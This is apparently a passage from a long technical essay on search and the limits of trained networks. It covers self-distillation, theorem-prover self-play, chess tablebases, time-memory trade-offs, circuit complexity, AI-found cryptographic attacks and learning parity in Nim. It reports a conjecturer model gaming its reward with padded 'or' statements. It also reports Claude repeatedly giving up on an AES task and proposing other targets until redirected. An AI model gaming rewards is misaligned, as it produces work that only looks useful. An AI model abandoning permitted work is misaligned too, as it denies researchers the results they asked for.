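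The test used Qwen3-8B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The untrained model had a pass@64 below 0.5 on nineteen of them, and below 0.03 on nine of these. A pass@64 of 0.03 means that about one attempt in 2,100 succeeds. The table shows how often each method found a solution within 2,750 attempts.

| Method | Nine very hard problems | All nineteen |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the unchanged model | 41.5% | 72.3% |
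| Putting past feedback in the prompt | 35.6% | 68.4% |
| Test-Time Self-Distillation | 53.2% | 78% |

The threefold reduction in attempts given in the paper's summary holds at one point on the curve for the very hard problems, where each method has a 22% chance of having found a solution. Averaged over the nine problems, self-distillation needed 1,739 attempts and plain sampling needed 2,180, a 1.2-fold reduction. This average understates the gain somewhat, because a run that never succeeds is counted as 2,750 attempts. But self-distillation was slower than sampling on four of the nine problems.

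The baseline is also very noisy. Plain sampling averages 1,466 attempts on each of those same four problems, which is exactly the average for one success in the 2,944 samples drawn per problem. It never succeeded on the other five. The 41.5% therefore rests on four successes in about 26,500 samples, and one more or one fewer would move it by ten points, which is about the size of the gap between the methods.

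The best evidence is one problem that neither plain sampling nor feedback in the prompt ever solved. Self-distillation solved it after 321 attempts, and its average shows that at least two of its five runs succeeded. On 15 of the 19 problems, the model could not write a correct program when it first saw the feedback, so the feedback helped without giving the answer away. In their slides for *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, Hübotter and colleagues note that feedback in the prompt was behind even before the conversation outgrew the model's context window. That happens after 800 to 1,000 attempts, so the context limit does not explain why the method did badly.

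The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. During ordinary training, it clearly beat GRPO with larger models but did worse than GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion weights.

Updating the weights for each problem can hurt performance where successes are common. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) tested this on GPU kernels, small programs for graphics chips, where the reward is how much faster the new program runs. The starting model wrote a correct and faster program in 53.3% of attempts, and 16 attempts almost always included one. After one to five updates with GRPO, the best version succeeded in only 30.6% of attempts, because the updates had concentrated on mediocre programs that happened to work early. This is compatible with the results of methods built for hard discovery problems, since Barnes made far fewer updates and started from a model that already succeeded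 about half the time. It makes sense to adapt the model only when sampling does not work.

### How theorem provers got past their plateaus

Formal theorem proving has had two problems for years. In the programming language Lean, a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof exactly, so a nearly correct proof earns no credit. A prover also has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level, so it depends on a fixed list of statements, some trivial and some far too hard.

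*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) showed that expert iteration can work on statements supplied without proofs if they vary enough in difficulty. The prover proved the easy statements, trained on those proofs, and went on to harder ones, eventually including some from high-school olympiads. Continuous improvement might then depend mainly on producing enough statements of the right difficulty.

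A fixed list of problems yields fewer new proofs over time, however. Dong and Ma (2025) report in *STP* that expert iteration quickly reaches a plateau because correct proofs are scarce. *OptProver* (2026), a prover for optimization problems, gained most in its first round and less in each later one. The paper attributes this partly to longer proofs, which leave little room for error. Failed attempts also take a lot of compute. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 processor-days, or about 55 years on a single processor, for expert iteration on one large set of Lean problems.

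#### Starting over from a clean copy

Some provers plateau because they come to rely on certain kinds of proof. In building BFS-Prover-V2, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran about ten million tree searches per round over some three million problems. The prover got very good at some kinds of proof and stopped finding others.

A procedure called a soft reset broke the plateau. The current prover solves all the old problems again, often with shorter proofs. A filter then removes most of the steps, both those to which the model assigns very high probability and those to which it assigns very low probability. A fresh copy of the base model trains on what remains. The new prover is weaker at first, but within a few rounds it passes the old one's best score. The reset changes the proofs, the filter and the starting weights all at once, so it is hard to know which change caused the improvement.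 The improvement does show that the plateau was not due to the compute budget.

The filter on surprising steps seems at odds with Barnes's results. Barnes found that the correct GPU programs with the lowest probability under the model were usually the fastest, while Xin and colleagues found that surprising proof steps were mostly clumsy, such as a powerful command with a string of unnecessary settings. Low probability alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a correct answer is clever or merely messy.

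After training, the prover is paired with a planner, a general reasoning model that proposes intermediate statements for it to prove one at a time. The prover can use each statement it has proved as a known fact in the rest of the proof. If it gets stuck, the planner can revise the plan. The complete system proved 95.08% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and 41.4% of ProofNet, which covers university mathematics.

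#### Using the failed proofs

Lean's error messages can also supply training data. *BFS-Prover* (2025) recorded the steps that Lean rejected and trained the model to prefer valid ones. *Compile to Compress* (2026) had its prover keep repairing its last failed proof until a proof passed or the budget ran out, then trained it on the successful repairs. This training has to be repeated because a prover trained to fix its old mistakes makes new ones.

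A search that fails to prove its target may still have proved something else. Hindsight relabeling takes a statement that the search did reach and stores it as a theorem with its proof. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* combined this with a second model role, the conjecturer, which invents new statements for the prover. Without the relabeled examples, the conjecturer mostly produced trivial statements, and its most common conclusion was often 0 = 0.

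#### Inventing the next problem

Dong and Ma also addressed the plateau with a conjecturer, which they trained to write statements that the current prover could barely prove. In principle this gives the prover an endless supply of problems at its own level, as self-play does for a chess program. But the conjecturer and prover cooperate instead of competing, and most of the theory of self-play covers only competition, as *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) notes.

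*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran such a loop for much longer than earlier work, and it went wrong. A 7-billion-parameter prover was given 3,323 Lean problems and eight attempts at each per round. For each problem still unsolved, the conjecturer wrote a simpler related one. The conjecturer got no reward if the prover failed every attempt at the new problem or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise, its reward rose with the problem's difficulty.

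Over a long training run, the conjecturer learned to exploit the reward. It wrote statements with many alternatives joined by "or", which were hard enough to earn the reward but taught the prover nothing useful. Such statements grew from under 10% of the original problems to more than 80% of the conjecturer's output, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long.

To address this, they added a third role, the guide. The guide is a copy of the same model that scores each new problem on its relevance to the unsolved one and on how cleanly it is written. The conjecturer's old reward is multiplied by this score. With the guide, the conjecturer's statements stayed about as long and as simple as the original ones.

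Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of problems it would eventually solve. The curve levels off at 67.1% for the full method and 65.5% without the guide. The guide adds only 1.6 points, slightly more than the 1.1 points below which they treat differences with caution. A conjecturer that works toward particular unsolved problems accounts for the larger gain, about seven points over ordinary reinforcement learning. A conjecturer without information about which problems were unsolved gave no improvement.

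Bailey and colleagues also tried a conjecturer that never trains, as in AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof generates millions of variants of its hardest problems and trains on them. In the smaller experiment of Bailey and colleagues, the fixed conjecturer beat plain reinforcement learning but fell behind both versions that learned. The prover soon mastered every problem the fixed conjecturer could write, which left it without useful problems to train on.

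After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-weight model had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a related 671-billion-weight model solved with four attempts per problem. But the small model had made about 1,900 attempts per problem, counting those at invented problems. A better measure of the method is its success on the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Self-play with the guide solved almost 10% of these within eight million attempts and was still steadily solving more. The fitted curve implies that about a third of all the problems would stay unsolved however long the loop ran, so the conjecturer had raised the plateau but not removed it. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will need a guide that also learns.

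## Problems too large or too sequential for a fast network

A lab with unlimited training compute could finish any of these searches, but it would still have to fit the results into a network of limited size that answers in a limited number of steps. Chess endings are a good example of the storage problem because programmers have already finished the search there and the size of the results is known.

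### Chess endings as a finished table

An endgame tablebase lists every legal position with a few pieces on the board, kings included, and gives the outcome of each under perfect play. Programs build it backward, starting by marking every checkmate as lost for the side to move. They then mark a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. They repeat this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. During a game, a chess program only needs to look up the positions one move ahead.

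The Syzygy tables, which most chess engines use, store the result of each position and the distance to the next capture or pawn move.

| Pieces on the board | Legal positions | Size of the tables | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | about 1 GB | |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | about 150 GB | about 150-fold |
| 7 | 424 trillion | about 18 TB | about 120-fold |

Endgame tables grow quickly because each new piece can be any of ten kinds (queen, rook, bishop, knight or pawn, in either color) on any of about sixty empty squares, which makes 600 possibilities. The order in which the pieces arrive doesn't matter, so 600 is divided by the number of pieces other than kings. That gives a growth factor of 150 for the sixth piece and 120 for the seventh. An eighth would multiply the size by about 100, to nearly two petabytes. At the tables' current rate of about a third of a bit per position,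 a table for all of chess, which has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions by John Tromp's estimate, would fill about 2 × 10^43 bytes.

The largest chess network of Ruoss and colleagues has 270 million weights, or about half a gigabyte at two bytes each, so even the five-piece tables would not fit into it. Yet it plays well with all 32 pieces on the board. It stores regularities that hold across many positions rather than the individual positions, and it makes mistakes where those regularities fail.

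Whether a network can replace a table therefore depends on how regular the answers are. King and queen against a lone king is a win for the queen's side except in a few positions, and a few lines of code can list the exceptions. At the other extreme, the seven-piece Lomonosov tables, which researchers in Moscow finished in 2012, contain a position where mate takes 549 moves, and strong players can see no plan in most of them. Even those moves follow from the rules of chess, which fit on a few pages. The tables hold almost no information beyond the rules. They hold finished computation, and nobody knows a much shorter way to write most of it down. (A language model that has memorized a catalog of cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits, has a small table of the same sort.)

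### Trading memory for time

Cryptographers have long studied methods that fall between looking up every answer and searching from scratch. Suppose a function *f* turns each of *N* possible keys into an output, and an attacker who sees an output *y* wants the key that produced it. Trying every key takes up to *N* evaluations of *f* and no memory, while storing all *N* keys with their outputs in a table lets the attacker find the key with one lookup.

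Martin Hellman found a compromise in 1980. His method starts from a random key and applies *f* repeatedly for *t* steps, storing only the first and last points of this chain. To invert *y*, it applies *f* repeatedly, starting from *y*, until the result matches a stored last point. It then recomputes that chain from its first point until it reaches *y*. The point just before *y* is the key.

With *m* chains, a table covers about *mt* keys. Once *mt*² reaches *N*, new chains mostly run into old ones, so Hellman stops there and builds *t* separate tables, each with a slightly altered version of *f*. The memory is then *M* = *mt*. The time is *T* = *t*², because the attacker walks up to *t* steps in each of *t* tables. Since *mt*² = *N*,

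*T* · *M*² = *N*².

If memory and time are equal, both are *N*^(2/3). The derivation assumes that *f* behaves like a random function. Amos Fiat and Moni Naor later gave a method that works for every function but has a weaker trade-off, *T* · *M*³ = *N*³, or *N*^(3/4) each when time and memory are equal.

The old American encryption standard DES had 56-bit keys, so *N* is 2^56, or 7.2 × 10^16. The table below ignores constant factors and assumes a billion evaluations per second and 16 bytes per entry.

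| Method | Storage | Time per key |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every key | none | up to 2.3 years |
| Fiat and Naor | 70 TB | 73 minutes |
| Hellman | 2.8 TB | 3 minutes |
| Full table | 1.2 million TB | one lookup |

Building Hellman's tables takes about as long as one exhaustive search, 2.3 years. By the formula for when amortizing saves time overall, the tables make up for this after one or two keys.

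A better method than Hellman's might exist. The best proven limit, due to Andrew Yao, is only that *M* · *T* must be at least about *N*, which leaves room for a method that needs *N*^(1/2) of each. For a 128-bit key, that would mean 2^64 of each instead of Hellman's 2^85. In 2019, Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dmitry Kogan proved that raising Yao's limit would also yield new lower bounds on certain circuits, which helps explain why nobody has raised it in three decades.

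These formulas give a rough upper limit for neural networks. An ordinary transformer uses each weight about once per token, so its memory and its time per token are of the same order. With a trillion weights (about 2^40), one pass could invert a random-looking function on keys of at most 80 bits under Yao's limit, while Hellman's method would reach about 60 bits. Training would also have to store Hellman's chains in the weights, which nobody has shown it can do.

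Websites store passwords after scrambling them with a one-way function, which attackers used to invert with tables of precomputed chains like Hellman's. Many sites now add a few random characters, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it. Attackers then have a different function to invert for each user, and work done for one doesn't carry over to the next, so such a table is useless. Kim, Wu and colleagues, by contrast, assumed in their mathematical model that all problems draw on the same limited set of hard steps.

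Both limits apply when the attacker can only evaluate the function. Knowing its internal structure can make a table more useful. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that Claude Mythos Preview found on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Earlier attacks stored intermediate results in a large table, and one stage had to look up 256 variants of each value, one for each guess about part of the key. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 variants, so a single lookup covers them all. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but the net gain was still 200- to 800-fold. The attack remains impractical because it needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages.

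### What small circuits cannot do, if a conjecture holds

Circuit complexity already provides a mathematical theory of what weights can hold. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates that computes an answer from its input. In ordinary complexity theory, one program handles inputs of every length, but circuit theory also allows a separate circuit for each length, with no limit on the effort spent designing it. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that trained weights fit this description because long offline training produces a fixed circuit.

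SAT, the standard hard problem in this field, is the problem of deciding whether a formula of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" is true for some assignment of values. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if SAT had circuits whose size grew only polynomially with the length of the formula, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Michael Sipser then strengthened the result by showing that it would collapse to its second level.

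The hierarchy sorts questions by how often they switch between "there is" and "for every". SAT is on the first level because the question is only whether there is a solution. The second level includes questions like "is there a move after which every reply loses?" Each further switch adds a level. Complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems that are not in the level below.

The proof starts with a question of the form "for every *y*, is there a *z* that fits?" A circuit that decides SAT can also be used to find solutions, by fixing one variable at a time and checking whether a solution is still possible. So if SAT has small circuits, there is a small circuit that finds a fitting *z* for every *y* that has one. The original question is then equivalent to "is there a small circuit whose output fits for every *y*?" This reverses the order of "for every" and "there is", and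 repeating the step reduces any fixed number of alternating blocks of quantifiers to two.

The theorem holds however a network's weights were obtained. If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, no amount of training compute will produce polynomial-size networks that solve every SAT instance at every length. A chain of thought does not help unless its length grows faster than any polynomial, because a polynomial number of passes through fixed weights is a polynomial-size circuit. The same is true of a tree search that calls the network a polynomial number of times.

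But nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. In October 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson noted that the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI had just released did not include a proof of P ≠ NP, the statement that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. According to Aaronson (2026), a proof that small circuits fail on problems vastly harder than SAT is also still missing.

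In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each settled a related algebraic question by proving Valiant's conjecture that the permanent, a sum over a grid of numbers that resembles the determinant, has no polynomial-size circuits made of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's lower bound on the number of gates for an *n* × *n* grid is exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)). If the constant hidden by the Ω were 1, the bound at *n* = 1,000 would be about 500,000 gates, fewer than the million numbers in the grid. So a theorem can rule out small circuits for all large grids and still place no useful limit on a grid of a thousand rows.

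#### Fixed sizes, approximate answers, typical instances

The Karp–Lipton theorem also has no bearing on any single problem size. Checking one assignment against a formula of about a hundred clauses takes perhaps ten thousand gates. A circuit of a trillion gates has room for a hundred million checkers in parallel, enough to test every assignment to 26 variables, so a network of that size could in principle answer any such SAT question in one pass. Each additional variable doubles the number of checkers needed, and 36 variables would take about a thousand times as many.

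A faster algorithm for large inputs may also give no speedup at practical sizes. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which each clause has three variables, takes at least 2^(*cn*) time on *n* variables for some fixed *c* above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on Computational Complexity explains that OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes 2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)) time, apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic (2026) reached the same conclusion separately in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and its model needed 14 million output tokens to find the core algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates that the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm still tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more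 than 39,000 digits. The refutation also doesn't affect Karp–Lipton, because the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

The theorem as stated covers only exact answers, but for some problems the same argument rules out approximate ones. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a certain kind of equation system in which 99% of the equations can hold together, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as SAT) to find values that satisfy even 1% of them. Polynomial-size networks that always found such values could be turned into polynomial-size networks for SAT, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, so they are as unlikely to exist as networks that always give exact answers.

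These results concern the worst instance of each size, and most instances that people care about are not the worst. Engineers routinely solve SAT formulas with more than a million variables when checking chip designs, because the formulas reflect the structure of the chips. Random 3-SAT formulas are usually easy as well, except near a ratio of about 4.27 clauses per variable, where roughly half have a solution. A model can also give a probability when it can't compute the answer, and Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, argues that this is how machine learning handles complex systems. Karp–Lipton is therefore little help in predicting whether a network will do well on the formulas from next month's chips. If the conjecture holds, though, it does rule out solving every SAT instance with networks whose size grows only polynomially with the formula.

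### Computations that need many steps in a row

A network can also have too few layers for a problem. In some problems, such as the earlier example of repeated squaring, each step needs the result of the one before, and a transformer can take only as many such steps per token as it has layers.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that transformers with realistic numerical precision can compute in one pass only what constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can compute. (A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and constant depth means that longer inputs get more gates but no more layers.) In a companion paper, they showed that a transformer that writes a chain of thought of *t* tokens can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

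*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for circuits. With *T* tokens of reasoning, a transformer of fixed depth can compute whatever a circuit with *T* gates can, however deep that circuit is. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on serial problems, including iterated squaring and composing permutations, and found that shallow networks did far better when they wrote out the steps.

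Those two problems look alike but differ in how sequential they are. Composing permutations is like following five cups through a long series of shuffles. Tracking the cups one shuffle at a time takes 1,024 steps for 1,024 shuffles. But every pair of neighboring shuffles can be combined into one at the same time, which leaves 512 shuffles, then 256, and only one after ten rounds. A network of moderate depth could do this in a single pass and would fail only on extremely long series.

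Iterated squaring allows no such pairing. Starting with 2 and repeatedly squaring, keeping only the remainder after division by 77, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on. Combining two squarings gives a fourth power, which itself takes two squarings to compute, so pairing saves nothing. Knowing that 77 = 7 × 11 does help, because it reveals that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 30 steps. The exponent after a thousand squarings, 2^1000, can then be replaced by its remainder after division by 30, which is 16. The answer is the remainder of 2^16 after division by 77, which is 9, and the calculation takes about fifteen steps. With a 600-digit divisor whose factors are unknown, the cycle is too long to find.

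In 1999, Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings in sequence and was meant to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor. Each squaring needs the result of the one before it, so a faster processor would have helped him but more processors would not.

For a task like this, the fast policy has to write out the steps too. Training can make the steps more reliable but can't reduce their number, so each attempt takes about as much compute as before. Looped networks, like the one that solved hard Sudoku puzzles, don't have to write out the steps, but they still need compute for every pass through the loop.

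The need for many layers is a well-supported conjecture, like the hardness of SAT. When the 2025 post on nonuniform circuits appeared, no proof had ruled out that constant-depth threshold circuits could solve even problems thought to need exponential time. According to the post, it would still be incredibly surprising if they could solve everything that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time.

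### Comparing many candidates in one pass

Search usually means scoring many candidates and keeping the best. A program does this with one scoring routine, run once per candidate. A transformer can't reuse its weights this way within a single token position, because each layer acts there only once, on one list of numbers. To score a thousand candidates there, it needs a thousand copies of the scoring circuit. If the circuit takes ten million weights, a thousand copies take ten billion, and a million copies take ten trillion. The 26-variable SAT circuit had the same problem.

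The network applies the same weights at every position, so if the prompt lists the candidates, or the model writes them out in its chain of thought, it can score each one where it appears and compare the scores afterward. This works best if the model knows what to look for before it reads the list. The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues go further and evaluate each legal move in a separate forward pass.

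A network can still compare three or four moves internally, as one of Leela's networks seems to do, and candidates can share parts of a calculation. But a large internal search is an inefficient use of weights, so a policy does better to leave most of the comparing to an outer search, as in AlphaZero.

### Structure that nobody had noticed

Few of these limits have been proven, apart from those on problems like storing truly random data. When cryptographers call a problem hard, they mostly mean that many people have looked for a shortcut without finding one, and in 2026 AI systems found several such shortcuts.

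Some of the discoveries save little computation. For half a century, computer scientists had conjectured that checking whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero takes time close to *n*². Aaronson writes that Virginia Williams and Josh Alman refuted this in October 2026 with a method that takes about *n*^1.9992, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. For a billion numbers, the method saves less than 2% of the time, before counting its overhead.

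HAWK, a more serious case, is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Its security rests on the difficulty of working out how one lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, has been rotated into another. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but had left open whether this was possible.

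Claude Mythos Preview found the symmetry. It worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, and its human operator was not an expert in lattice cryptography. One copy of the model had dismissed the key idea as infeasible before a second copy found out how to use it. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, or from 585 years to under five minutes at a billion steps per second. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day.

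The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time. According to Anthropic, doubling the key size would restore the old security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. A single 60-hour search reduced the computation needed for every later instance, which is a clear case of amortization, but it produced an algorithm rather than a fast network. Each key still requires its own search, and even 2^38 steps (about 275 billion) are too many dependent, exact operations to expect from a trained policy.

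The same project also showed that a policy's expectations can block a search. In early runs, Claude kept concluding that AES was too well studied to improve on, and it looked only for easy attacks or proposed switching to a different target. The researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. Claude then used about a billion output tokens to reach the finished attack. When an AI system finds nothing, it may therefore have hardly searched.

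#### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on the lattice problems behind NIST's new encryption standards. Many systems use *structured* lattices, in which an algebraic rule lets a short list of numbers describe a large grid, making keys smaller and programs faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks ignore this rule. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that uses it.

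*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time as about *n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*), where *n* is the size of each structured block and *k* is the number of blocks. For a fixed *k* this is *quasi-polynomial*, slightly slower than polynomial time and far faster than exponential time.

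The attack gains most as *n* grows, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and raise their security by adding blocks. The attack's constants are also enormous. At *n* = 256, *n*^(log *n*) is only 2^64, yet CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible. CIRG still expects the new attack to improve and recommends that users pick the highest security level they can support.

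Lattice cryptography had seemed better protected than most against surprises of this kind, because some of its security proofs connect typical instances to worst ones. Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev proved in 2012 that breaking random instances of one structured problem would also solve the worst cases of a problem about ideal lattices. This guarantee is much stronger than SAT's, since typical SAT instances can be easy while the worst stay hard. But its value depends on the assumption that the worst cases are hard. In June 2026, months before Anthropic's announcement, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein argued on the cr.yp.to blog that attacks had already damaged ideal lattices so badly that no expert would now rely on them as a foundation.

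Unstructured lattices fared better. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on them and no improved classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and that other results in the release strengthen the theory behind them. The panel counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. It also asks AI labs to publish which systems resisted attack, what they tried and how much effort they spent. Such records would help show whether a task resists amortization or whether nobody has searched hard enough for a shortcut.

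## Answers that depend on every part of the input

The cryptographers in the previous section could not be sure whether a shortcut existed. Other tasks have a known shortcut that would fit into a tiny network, but training still fails to find it. The best-studied of these are tasks whose answer depends on every part of the input.

### Why parity is hard to learn

The *parity* of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so anyone who sees 29 bits of a random 30-bit string can only guess. In chess, by contrast, seeing half of the board helps, because a side that is a queen ahead there will probably win.

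Gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, needs partial clues to the answer. At each step it estimates how a small change to each weight would change the average error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Early in training, a network responds to a few bits or to rough totals. None of these correlates with parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), so the gradient doesn't show which way to change the weights. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) summarizes a 2017 proof that the gradient's information about the target function shrinks in proportion to 1/2ⁿ for random strings of n bits. In the experiments that accompanied the proof, ordinary networks did no better than guessing on 30-bit strings.

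The statistical-query argument shows that a learner restricted to approximate averages over the data gains little from each one. Suppose the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of *d* input bits, and the learner can query the average of any bounded quantity, with an error of up to τ. A gradient is such an average, so *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) counts gradient methods with imprecise gradients among these learners. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of one query's correlations with all 2^*d* parities therefore add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ. A single answer is within the allowed error for all the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the intuition behind the full proof. With *d* = 100 and τ = 1/1,000, one query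 can test about a million of the 1.3 × 10^30 candidates, so the learner needs around 10^24 queries.

A learner that uses individual examples avoids this problem. Each example is a linear equation in 100 unknowns, which represent whether each bit is in the subset. Slightly more than 100 random examples almost always determine the solution, and a computer finds it with about a million simple operations. But this method works only if every label is right. If 5% of labels are wrong, 100 labels are all correct only 0.6% of the time. Known algorithms that tolerate wrong labels take far longer.

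The statistical-query bound doesn't settle what happens in a game such as Nim, described below. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bound applies to the parity of an unknown subset of the bits and assumes that the errors in the averages are as unhelpful as possible. It doesn't cover the parity of *all* the bits, although in practice gradient methods learn that no more easily. A network contrived to solve the equations internally can even learn any parity by ordinary training.

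### Nim and the nim-sum

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Joe Shipman, quoted in the mailing-list reply *AI Challenge* (Mossakowski, 2017), proposes Nim as a test for programs that learn from self-play, because correct play depends on a global rule that any local change can upset. He wanted dozens or hundreds of heaps, which people can still handle easily.

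To find a winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and take the parity of each column. For the board [1, 3, 5, 7, 9]:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity of the column | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is the *nim-sum*, here 9. A player who faces a nim-sum of zero loses against correct play. Any move from zero changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd. From any nonzero nim-sum, some move makes all the columns even again. The player who keeps returning the nim-sum to zero takes the last counter.

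To return the nim-sum to zero, a player adds it to one heap in binary without carrying, then cuts that heap down to the result. Here the nim-sum is 9, so the only winning move is to remove the whole heap of 9. The heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 would have to grow to 8, 10, 12 and 14, but heaps can only shrink.

A small network can apply this rule. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes one for three heaps of up to seven counters, with weights written directly instead of learned. A full check of the game tree showed that it never loses from any of the 448 winnable positions, out of 512 in total. The weights can therefore hold the answer in Nim, but it is difficult to find such weights by training.

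### AlphaZero on five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available, and every impartial game in which the last player to move wins is mathematically equivalent to a Nim heap. The boards had heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The network read the board as a string with one symbol per counter, using a 128-unit recurrent layer, which takes in one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones.

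| Heaps | Positions | Moves at the start | Simulations per move | Accuracy of the value network | Accuracy of always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 25 | 50 | 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 36 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 49 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

With five heaps, the policy's first choice was a winning move much more often than a random choice would be, but with seven it was hardly better than random. The program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it stayed flat after about 420 rounds of training.

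The last column gives a baseline derived from the nim-sum rule. Only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions have a nim-sum of zero, so a program that called every position a win would also score 90%. The 50% score with seven heaps is what we would expect from guessing. In self-play, the winner and loser move alternately, so about half of the training labels are "win" whatever the true values are, and a network that has learned only this balance will be right about half the time.

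Individual positions show how the loop breaks down. On the five-heap opening, which begins every game, the policy gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. On [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], a position from later in the game, it gave 97.4% to a losing move, taking eight from the heap of 9. The only winning move takes seven, and the search still had not found it after more than four million simulations. The reported visit shares imply that the search tried it once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in all. As in the three-move example in the section on AlphaZero, a move with almost no prior probability gets almost no visits. The whole game has only 3,840 positions, so a program that checked them all would find the winning move immediately.

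Search did find the winning move in a six-heap position, [1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10]. The policy's four highest-ranked moves all lost there, but the probability on its top move was lower, at 47.4%. The winning move received 0.3% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 54% after 65,536 and 99% after four million.

On the seven-heap opening, the policy spread its probability almost evenly and the value network rated every move near zero. The winning moves are taking three from the heap of 9, seven from the heap of 11, and eleven from the heap of 13. (The paper lists the first as taking seven from the heap of 9, which loses.) After four million simulations, the winning moves from the heaps of 11 and 13 had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than the 2% that an even split would give them. The gain from search, *g*, had fallen to about zero.

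### Is parity to blame?

Zhou and Riis conclude from two controlled experiments that the failure comes from the neural networks' trouble with parity, not from self-play itself.

The first experiment replaced the networks with lookup tables that store a separate entry for every five-heap position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, twice the network's, which is good evidence that the network was limiting performance with five heaps. But the table's value accuracy was also about 80%, below the 90% that always answering "win" would score, so even the table was far from mastering the game. A table also can't generalize, so the experiment can't be extended to boards with many more positions than training games can reach.

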